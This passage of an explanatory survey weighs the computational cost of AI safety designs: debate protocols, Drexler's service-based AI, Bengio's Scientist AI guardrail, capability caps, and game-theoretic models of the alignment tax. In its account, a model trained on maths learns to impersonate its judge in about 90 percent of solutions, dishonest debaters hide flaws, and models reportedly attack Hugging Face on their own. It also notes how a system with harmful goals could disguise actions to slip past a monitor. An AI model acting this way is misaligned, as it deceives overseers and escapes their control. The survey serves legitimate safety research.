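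They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. Knowing which one would let someone find a factor, so an honest debater who can't factor the number can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

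Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this example because the two arguments look so different. In the physics debates, though, honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. One honest argument had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in a single part to favour the right side. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99 percent certain, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being sound. A judge who can't tell 99 percent from 100 percent therefore can't tell a good argument from one that is probably wrong.

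The remedy is to check enough steps to find any flaw. But then people can trust only arguments that are small compared with the computation available in training. Barnes and Christiano think this may be an important limit on both amplification and debate.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out all T steps of the argument. The other debater points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater wins with O(T log T) computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so honest debate takes up to about 20 times as much computation as the argument itself, ignoring a constant factor.

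The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- A person could verify the whole argument by reading every step.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge any step.
- Each debater can question separate copies of the other, which do not know what has been said elsewhere in the debate.
- When people's judgments vary, the conclusion does not depend too much on small changes in them.

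The last assumption is that if the probability of each judgment shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most K points. The honest debater's work and the number of human judgments both grow with K². Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. People who write proofs like this rarely try to keep the constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer judgments.

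A larger problem is that T is the length of the argument that people can check, which may be much longer than the computation the model needed to find the answer. If the model needs 1,000 steps and the checkable argument needs a million, just writing out the argument takes 1,000 times as many steps as finding the answer. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the human-readable version can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

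In this design, the debate continues after training without human judges. Developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, so every use requires the extra computation.

### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, which is meant to keep debates short without rewarding obfuscation. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

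Suppose one of five subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-five chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it is off by only 0.2. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.04, so she gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth. A whole debate takes at most about

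$$\frac{q \cdot 2^{3q} \cdot n \cdot d^3}{\eta^2}$$

calls to a model like Alice, leaving out a constant factor. Here *q* is the number of subclaims at each split, *d* the number of levels, *n* the length of the question and η the small advantage that a dishonest Alice may keep. The factor q·2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims, 163,840 for five and more than 10 billion for ten.

An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if a small change in each subclaim's probability changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ times as much. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A chain of *q* steps that must all hold has a ρ of *q*, so longer chains are less stable.

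Stability affects the bound on computation. Honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), and η must be smaller than that for the rewards to distinguish honest from dishonest play. With ρ = 4 and four levels, the reward is 1/1,024, so dividing by η² multiplies the bound by more than a million. A tree with 5 subquestions and four levels has only 625 endpoints, so checking all of them would take far less computation. By this bound, the protocol can use less computation than writing out the whole argument only if ρ² is smaller than *q*, and then only for very long arguments. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator may need much less.

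Bob can defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct, so the protocol errs on the side of safety and rejects some correct arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Training with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured what debate adds when a model is trained on maths problems. The same model, given different instructions for each role, played Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model with fixed weights then judged whether Alice was right. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

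The baseline model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A model trained on verified answers reached 77.3 percent, but such answers would not exist for the tasks that most need debate.

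This stability took more computation. Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. To keep training stable, the researchers also reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, by three quarters. Separate models for Alice and Bob would double the memory required. Kenton and colleagues list these demands but do not give a total. All of them arise during training, and the finished model can answer without a debate.

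They also had to limit Bob's criticism to 150 words, because in early tests he won almost every debate by writing at length. When the judge could not reason before deciding, giving Alice another turn to reply raised accuracy nearly to the level that a stronger judge reached without that turn. So extra computation by the debaters can partly make up for a weaker judge.

### One critique instead of a long debate

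Some of the computation in a debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. They compared debate with a format in which the model defends its own answer without a critic, and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

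Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Adding a second defender to the one-sided format, which gave it more computation, did not close its gap with debate on the programming tasks.

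Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. An answer and a verdict take two calls, adding one critique makes three, and a debate with two rounds of speeches takes at least six. If every call uses the same amount of computation, one critique multiplies the total by 1.5, while the two-round debate multiplies it by at least 3. Elasky and colleagues tested only the labelling of finished answers, so longer debates may still be useful in training.

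Weak judges may also do better when the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a test in which two models worked through their disagreements step by step until they agreed. The weakest judges scored 6.3 percent higher than with debate, but the stronger ones scored 2.8 and 3.7 percent lower.

### Human judges

Most of these experiments use an AI judge, although debate was designed for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then read a debate and chose again. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of at most 100 words.

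Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Some began below chance because the study was designed so that about half started with a mistaken view of the topic. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that may be due to chance.

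An accuracy of 57.6 percent on a choice between two options is still low for a training signal, and the theorems assume a judge who is reliable on small questions. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but it takes several people's time for each question.

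## Designs with less autonomy or less hardware

Debate and amplification divide a hard question into pieces that people can check, while K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) divides the AI system. His Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a collection of systems that each provide a bounded service, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Together they could do whatever an AGI could, because one of the services is developing new services.

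### General capability without a general agent

Drexler observes that AI development today consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. AI systems could take over these jobs one at a time until they did nearly all the work. Better AI would then speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. For example, a development service would build and test a translator, which would stay unchanged until the developers replaced it. GOLEM, by contrast, keeps a fixed supervising program around a system that does rewrite itself.

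Drexler argues that CAIS sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. He offers engineering arguments for this, not measurements:

- A self-improving agent would need all the same abilities, including the ability to do AI research. Packing them into one agent makes the job harder without removing any of it.
- A translator doesn't need to carry the machinery of AI development. Developers can spend heavily once and spread the expense over every use. They can also pool experience, as when a fleet of self-driving cars supplies millions of miles of data a day.
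- Optimising a system for a bounded task removes computation that doesn't serve the task. Drexler writes that such components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".
- Basic research produces algorithms and training methods, which do nothing in the world by themselves, so it needs little human supervision. Applications need more, but people have to say what they want from an application anyway.

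He concludes that strongly self-modifying agents lose their instrumental value just as they become easier to build. Anyone able to build one could more easily have used the same technology earlier to automate AI research, so existing services would already do what people wanted the agent for.

Some of the safety measures that CAIS makes possible would still take extra computation. Drexler suggests comparing competing designs and having independent systems attack them. If developers commission three designs instead of one and run two reviews of each, and a review takes a fifth as much computation as a design, they use 3 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.2 times as much computation as they would for a single unreviewed design. They do this once per product, so design's share of the product's total computation shrinks as people use the product more.

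Drexler expects people to build AGI agents even with CAIS, unless someone actively stops them, because many want to and advanced services would make it easier. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that a combination of harmless services might start to behave like an agent.

### What a system gains by choosing for itself

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues the opposite. A tool AI only gives answers and people decide what to do with them, while an agent AI acts on its own answers. Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one.

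Branwen's case is partly about speed. If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person's approval, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

More surprisingly, agents should also be more intelligent than tools. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. An agent can also make useful choices about which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, how to design its successor and which experiments to run.

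Suppose a model has to find the dose, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which a drug becomes harmful. If the doses are chosen at random, it needs about 1,000 results to locate the threshold to within roughly 0.001. If it can choose each dose itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only 10 results. Branwen also cites AlphaGo, which learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

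Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and that training them can take much more computation. But he expects them to perform better eventually, by a margin that probably grows as hardware improves and tasks get harder. If he is right, the overhead of a tool could be below 1 for simple tasks and rise for harder ones, until no amount of computation lets the tool match an agent's performance.

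However, many of Branwen's examples are internal choices, such as how long to think or which stored examples to study, which a model can make without being able to send an email or move money. Drexler can accept all of these, and he argues that reinforcement learning fits within the services model. Their main disagreement is about tasks that a system can learn only by acting in the world for a long time, such as running a company. A bounded service may be much less capable at those tasks.

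### Agent teams and the price of coordination

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 support parts of both arguments. Branwen was right that developers would want systems that act, and coding agents choose which files to read, which tests to run and when to stop. But several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, which shows why Drexler preferred firm boundaries.

The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at coding by changing its own tools and working methods, and its gains were larger when already improved agents made the changes. Branwen predicted gains of this kind. But the agents changed only copies of themselves, and a fixed outside process tested and selected those copies. This is close to Drexler's account, in which the systems that build AI are products of AI research.

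Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a better test of dividing the work. Each intermediate theorem was a bounded task with a clear test of success, and nearly all the theorems the agents proved ended up in the final proof, so they duplicated little finished work. Measuring the overhead would still require comparing the team with a single agent proving the same theorem, and the share of finished theorems that were used leaves out failed attempts. The agents were copies of a general-purpose model rather than narrow specialists, and neither Drexler nor Branwen quite described general agents doing bounded tasks.

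Mathematics is unusually easy to divide, because the next agent needs only a theorem's statement to use the result. In other work, components have to share more background. Suppose a single agent uses 20 units of computation to read the background to a job and 100 to do the job. The table uses invented numbers to compare this with ways of splitting the job among five components.

| Arrangement | Reading | Work | Coordination | Total | Overhead |
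|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1 |
| Five components that each read everything | 100 | 100 | 20 | 220 | 1.83 |
| Five components that each read a fifth | 20 | 100 | 20 | 140 | 1.17 |
| Five specialists that each read a fifth and work with half the computation | 20 | 50 | 20 | 90 | 0.75 |

The overhead of splitting a job among specialists depends on how cleanly the job divides and on whether the specialists are more efficient. Splitting can also save computation on long jobs. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so one history of 100,000 tokens takes about five times as many comparisons as five histories of 20,000.

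Communication can cancel these savings. If 50 agents all exchange messages with one another, they form 1,225 pairs. If they all report to a coordinator, there are only 50 links, but the coordinator has to read every message and its mistakes affect the whole team. Restricting what each component knows, which Drexler recommends for safety, also reduces how much it has to read, as long as it doesn't need the missing information.

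### An AI that only estimates probabilities

A system that only answers questions may still have goals. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, although it had been trained only to predict text. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that a model trained to please people may learn to deceive them.

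Their alternative is Scientist AI, which tries to explain its data instead of imitating or pleasing anyone. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})$$

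The first term on the right, the prior, favours short theories. The second favours theories that predicted the data well.

The system averages over theories instead of relying on the most probable one. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chance that some action causes harm is 0, 1 and 50 percent under each, respectively. The action is safe under the most probable theory, but the average risk is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.053, or about 5 percent, which may be high enough for the system to refuse the action.

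Bengio and colleagues restrict the system to keep goals from emerging. Its training objective does not depend on anything that happens in the world, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next. People can also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it has no reason to consider the effects of answering.

They expect people to use it for scientific research, for building later AI systems more safely, and as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action would do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

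### Where Scientist AI uses its computation

Exact probabilities would take far too much computation. To infer from wet grass whether it rained, the system has to consider sprinklers, snow and everything else that nobody mentioned. With 30 unmentioned facts that could each be true or false, there are about a billion combinations. With 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30, as many as there are candidates in a blind search through 100-bit proofs.

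Bengio and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the sum quickly, using artificial examples that the world model generates. This moves most of the computation into training, as distillation does for amplification. Because developers can keep generating examples, computation, rather than the supply of human data, limits the network's accuracy. For hard questions, the system can also reason at run time by proposing explanations and checking how they change its estimate.

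The 2025 paper does not estimate the total and reports no known attempt to use these methods at the scale of the largest models. A guardrail would probably need that scale. Bengio, quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, considers it really important that the guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

A developer might then have to train two frontier models instead of one. If the guardrail used as much computation as the agent on every action, the inference overhead would be 2. Most actions are harmless, though, so the guardrail could analyze only a few at length. Suppose it makes a quick estimate for every action, using a tenth of the agent's computation, and then analyzes 2 percent of actions at length, using three times the agent's computation. The overhead would fall to 1 + 0.1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.16.

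### Does more computation make it safer?

Bengio and colleagues think current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation. They contrast these systems with Scientist AI, whose training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the prior and the data. More computation brings the network closer to that solution, so if they are right, Scientist AI should become safer as well as more accurate.

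The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computation. With finite computation, the network may miss a theory that explains the data better than those it has found, and it may get the details of a good theory wrong. Bengio and colleagues would reduce the first problem by giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. For the second, they suggest estimating how far off each probability might be and leaving a margin for that error.

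Because the guardrail allows for error in its risk estimates, a shortage of computation makes the system less useful. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action whose risk might exceed 1 percent. If it estimates the risk at 0.4 percent, give or take 0.3, it allows the action. If a less thoroughly trained network estimates the risk at 0.4 percent, give or take 0.8, it blocks the same action, because the risk could be as high as 1.2 percent. The developer can either pay for more training or accept that the system refuses more safe actions.

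Questions that contradict the data are another problem because their conditional probabilities are undefined, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues fear that a hidden agent could exploit this freedom, and they want the system to detect and refuse such questions.

### The 2026 safety argument

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work this out in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A first step separates facts from claims in the training data. An article stating that a drug works becomes the record "someone claimed that this drug works", with the source and date. The system, now called the Predictor, has to explain why someone made the claim, and the claim's truth is only one possible explanation.

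Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Ordinary code that people can inspect handles any actions. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger across many related questions. If that took 20 errors, each with an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10^−20. But real errors may not be independent, since a network that is weak in chemistry might misjudge many chemical risks at once. The proof assumes that harmful combinations of errors are rare among the networks training could start from, and the researchers argue that nothing in training favors them.

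The theorem is about hidden goals. It doesn't cover misuse or harm from unintended, uncoordinated mistakes, including those caused by too little data or computation, so a Predictor could satisfy it and still be too inaccurate to trust. It also measures safety against what the data imply, so the guardrail would miss a danger that the data don't reveal.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but give no finished method. A rough calculation suggests how much computation it might take. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. If a model as large as the Predictor read all the text and wrote a new version of the same length, it would use about two thirds as much arithmetic as training on the text once. A model a tenth of the size would use about 7 percent as much, and developers could reuse the rewritten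 text for later models.

### From predictor to agent

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is building Scientist AI. LawZero will use part of its C$300 million in backing from Canada and Germany for its own computing infrastructure, which it says it needs to pursue its research at scale, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

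Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that developers can make an AI honest by changing how they train it, particularly the training objective. Introducing the interview, Rob Wiblin says Bengio now believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports critics' view that Scientist AI may arrive too late because matching frontier models takes so much money. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction in November 2026, so its overhead is still debated.

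Turning a predictor into an agent could raise inference compute considerably. Suppose the surrounding code considers 20 possible actions at each step and queries the Predictor about how useful and how harmful each would be. That takes 40 queries per step, whereas an ordinary agent generates its next action directly. The code could drop poor candidates early, but it would then rely on whatever proposes the candidates.

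Other safeguards would add to this. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. In its example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

### Caps on memory and speed

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, would make an AGI safer by making it less capable. They take the name "artificial stupidity" from programs that make mistakes on purpose, such as chatbots that mistype words to seem human. Their aim is an AGI that is no more capable than an average person, and they propose several limits:

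- **Storage.** They consider more than about 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the system could then hold most of Wikipedia. They suggest using far less and cite Alan Turing's estimate that 10 million bits, a little over one megabyte, might be enough to pass as human in conversation.
- **Working memory.** The system could keep only two or three items in mind at once and would have to fetch everything else slowly.
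- **Processing.** It would pause before responding to images, and would take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes. If the delay grows with the number of bits needed to specify the choice, choosing among 64 equally likely options takes twice as long as choosing among 8.
- **Operations per second.** They cite an upper estimate for the human brain of 10^17, which is about what 100 Nvidia H100 chips can do.

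The storage limit would rule out most current language models. At 16 bits per weight, 10 gigabytes holds 5 billion weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy add limits on software, because a system with limited hardware could otherwise rent computing power online. Under their proposal, the system must not rewrite its own code, and its developers could encrypt the code to make that harder. They also suggest building in human biases. For example, an AGI that plans badly might fail to plan a takeover, but it would presumably also plan its ordinary work badly.

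In most of the other designs, the extra computation is a side effect that engineers can try to reduce without changing the protection, for example with a faster proof search or a chip that suits sparse networks. A cap on computation protects by limiting what the system can do. The overhead is about 1 for tasks that fit under the cap and infinite for tasks that need more computation than the cap allows.

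Better engineering therefore makes the cap less safe. If new algorithms do the same work with a tenth of the operations, a system limited to 10^17 operations per second can do what used to take 10^18. Lowering the cap would restore the protection but also bring back the loss of capability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy partly recognize this problem, noting that the brain's methods may be far from optimal, so an AGI with fewer operations than a brain could still outperform one.

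Limiting each system also does not limit what a group of them can do. A thousand capped systems that divide a job well could together outperform any person, so the cap would have to cover their total computation or their communication.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that general intelligence may be impossible under such heavy constraints. They also think that stopping an AGI from improving itself may be very hard and may conflict with keeping it open to correction. They write that even if the design worked, nobody could build a safe superintelligence from it.

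## Whether a more expensive safe design can compete

Most of the designs described so far need extra computation. The standard argument is that developers who adopt them will lose to rivals who don't. If a safeguard doubles one company's computing bill, a competitor without it can charge less or spend the difference on a more capable model. Customers and investors move to the competitor, and the careful company has to drop the safeguard or leave the market. Either way, people end up using the unsafe design.

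Christiano sees two ways to deal with the alignment tax. Developers could accept it, because they care enough about the outcome or because an agreement requires everyone to. Researchers could also reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by finding aligned versions of the algorithms that developers would use anyway. Reducing the tax makes it easier for developers to accept, since a company that would never use 100 times as much computation might use 1.1 times as much.

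A developer's willingness to pay may also depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its safeguards framework to state that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025).

### Christiano and Wei Dai on small gaps

About a decade ago, Christiano discussed this question with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. They considered Christiano's design for an AI that takes only actions its human overseer would approve of. Christiano guessed that a less careful developer would gain about 1 percent in efficiency, and probably less.

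He thought the careful majority could make up a gap that small. Large groups have economies of scale, and they can offer unsafe projects worse terms of trade. Governments could use a small tax to subsidize safe projects, or require everyone to keep a minimum level of human involvement. An unsafe project could move to a friendlier country or a black market, but it would lose much of the benefit of trading with the rest of the world.

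Christiano also argued that people could simply wait. Suppose unsafe projects start with 10 percent of the world economy and their growth rate is 1 percent higher than everyone else's. By the time the rest of the economy has grown a thousandfold, their share has risen only to about 11 percent. The same calculation gives very different results for larger advantages:

| Advantage in growth rate | Unsafe share after thousandfold growth |
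|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 100% | 99% |

Both men saw a weakness in this, because a 1 percent gain in productivity can raise profit by much more than 1 percent. If a company sells something for $100 that costs $95 to make, cutting the cost by 1 percent raises the profit by 19 percent, from $5 to $5.95. If growth follows profit, the unsafe share reaches 29 percent instead of 11 percent. Dai added that few buyers would want an AI that is 99 percent as efficient as the best one when they could have a copy of the best one. Christiano replied that a company earns these extra profits only by trading widely, which also makes the company easier to regulate.

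Dai asked how anyone would recognise an unsafe project if it used the same design with a less careful overseer. Christiano answered that a project has to skimp on something to gain efficiency, and inspectors can look for that. Dai thought outsiders would see only that a project was advancing unusually fast, which could have many explanations, while insiders would find justifications for what they were doing.

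Dai and Christiano disagreed mainly about the 1 percent. Dai pointed out that an AI might invent an improvement to itself, and a cautious overseer would want an explanation of why it was safe. Writing and checking that explanation could easily take more effort than the invention. Christiano proposed asking for explanations very rarely. If a check takes 100 times as much computation as the work it examines, and the overseer checks one action in 10,000, checking adds 1 percent. Dai replied that the AI would still have to predict the overseer's conclusion every time. Christiano thought the AI could usually act without doing so and work out its arguments if someone asked. He accepted that this depends on whether an overseer can be convinced of good plans at all.

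Christiano conceded that his remedies become less plausible as the gap grows, so economies of scale are unlikely to make a design like the weight-sparse network competitive, since it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Economies of scale could plausibly help a distilled or debate-trained model compete if its extra computation falls mostly in training.

### Yudkowsky on development time

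In 2017, Yudkowsky estimated how much longer a careful project would take than a careless one with the same ideas and similar computing resources. The careless project cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, while the careful one hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25 percent. He claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes three years, the careful one would then take at least four and a half, and if it takes six, at least eight.

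Part of his case comes from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free software at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons presumably work more slowly than they would if killing 10 percent of their patients were acceptable. Yudkowsky also listed work that a careful AI project would have to do:

- building extra parts for monitoring the system and making it readable
- checking each new optimisation method before using it
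- having people approve the system's major decisions
- stopping to investigate surprises instead of patching them

He expected to need more precautions than would turn out to matter, because nobody knows in advance which part will nearly fail.

These are analogies and a plausible list, and nobody has measured the delay. Still, 50 percent is modest for software that has to work the first time in conditions nobody can fully test. The claim also applies to designs with no computational overhead, because extra chips do little to speed up human review.

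Automation could make the delay from human review a greater disadvantage. Suppose a careless project takes 24 months and a careful one takes the same 24 months plus 12 months of human review. If AI agents do everything except the review ten times faster, the projects take 2.4 and 14.4 months, so the careful one takes six times as long, up from one and a half times. Speeding up the review tenfold as well would undo this increase, but only if people can trust the AI reviewer.

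### Rivals who buy computation

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turn the competition into a game. Each developer buys some amount of computation at price *r* and divides it between performance, *X_p*, and safety, *X_s*. These produce a level of performance *p* and a level of safety *s*:

$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

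*A* and *B* measure how productive the computation is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with it. The parameter θ describes the safety tax, and when it is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. The level *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance.

A developer's chance of winning the contest is its share of the total performance. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If anyone does, there is no prize and each developer *i* loses an amount *d*. With σ for the probability that nobody causes a disaster, developer *i* expects

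$$u_i = \sigma\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j} - (1-\sigma)\,d_i - r\,(X_{s,i}+X_{p,i})$$

An example shows why developers might cut safety that they would all prefer to keep. Two identical developers each spend one unit of computation on safety and one on performance, with *A* = 9, *B* = 1, α = β = 0.5, θ = 0 and *d* = 0.5. Each considers moving half of its safety computation to performance. The table gives a developer's expected payoff, excluding the cost of computation, which is the same in every case.

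| | Rival keeps its safety spending | Rival moves half |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its safety spending | 0.310 | 0.238 |
| Developer moves half | 0.317 | 0.247 |

Moving half gives a developer a slightly better result whatever the rival does. If both do this, they end up with 0.247 instead of 0.310, and the chance of a disaster rises from 19 to 25 percent. With *d* = 1, neither would move. So the outcome depends on how much of the damage the developers expect to bear themselves.

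In the full model, developers can choose any amounts. Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only their own choice. They then ask what happens when a government or chip supplier changes the price of computation.

With identical developers, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. The paper's introduction states this condition backwards. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and cheap chips let everyone spend four times as much on both safety and performance. That chance falls to 86 percent if θ is 1.5 and rises to 93 percent if θ is 0.5.

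The condition is closely related to the scaling exponents that Canale estimated. In the model, a developer who uses *k* times as much computation on performance needs *k*^(θβ/α) times as much on safety to keep the risk constant. When that exponent is above 1, safety takes a growing share of the budget, and making computation more expensive helps. Canale's exponent for adversarial training was 0.60, which would mean that cheaper computation helps with that problem, but the estimate covers only one kind of risk and comes from small open models.

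A subsidy that gives one developer a large enough discount makes a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, because that developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend freely on safety. A modest discount can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to the more safety-conscious developer, because the rivals cut safety to keep up. When θ is high, a discount does less harm if it goes to the more productive developer than if it goes to a laggard, because it widens the lead and relieves the pressure on the leader.

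Jensen and colleagues checked that these claims held by solving the game numerically for many parameter values, but they did not prove them. The game has a single round, everyone knows everyone's situation, and nobody can enter or leave. The prize is fixed, so a better system benefits a developer only by improving its chance of winning. If developers value performance for its own sake, a large subsidy no longer guarantees safety.

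Jensen concludes in a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. Discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because they reward the precaution directly.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simpler and harsher model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A parameter called enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

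If no team knows its own or any other team's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, between two teams removes the risk. If two teams at full enmity both know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

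In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer with a slightly worse system still has a good chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that developer always loses, so a small saving on safety can decide who wins. Both models treat safety as something that competitors trade away for speed, and neither estimates how large the tax is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, which here means choosing designs with a low overhead.

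### Paying only for dangerous actions

A developer can reduce total computation by using a computation-heavy safeguard only where it matters. For example, a safeguard that requires 100 times as much computation per action adds only about 10 percent to the total if it is used on 0.1 percent of actions.

But something has to select those actions. Suppose a selector uses 5 percent as much computation as the action it examines, and catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones. The overhead then depends mostly on how often it flags a harmless action by mistake:

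| Harmless actions flagged | Total overhead |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| 0.1% | 1.24 |
| 1% | 2.13 |
| 5% | 6.09 |

With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the selector flags about ten harmless actions for every dangerous one, and the developer spends a hundred times as much computation on every flagged action. Of a million actions, 1,000 are dangerous, and 50 of those go through without the safeguard. A system with harmful goals would try to make its actions look like the ones the selector ignores, so the real miss rate could be higher than in ordinary tests.

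Developers can more easily choose which steps need the extra computation if they arrange the work so that dangerous steps happen in only a few places. Companies do this when they let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else file a request. An agent that cannot send money or change a training run doesn't need the extra computation for most of what it does.

Using a safeguard for only a small share of actions reduces the computation needed for inference, but not for training. A weight-sparse network that handles only one action in 1,000 still needs its full training run. The method therefore suits safeguards that run during use, such as extra attempts, long debates or a slow monitor.

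### How far behind a costly design would be

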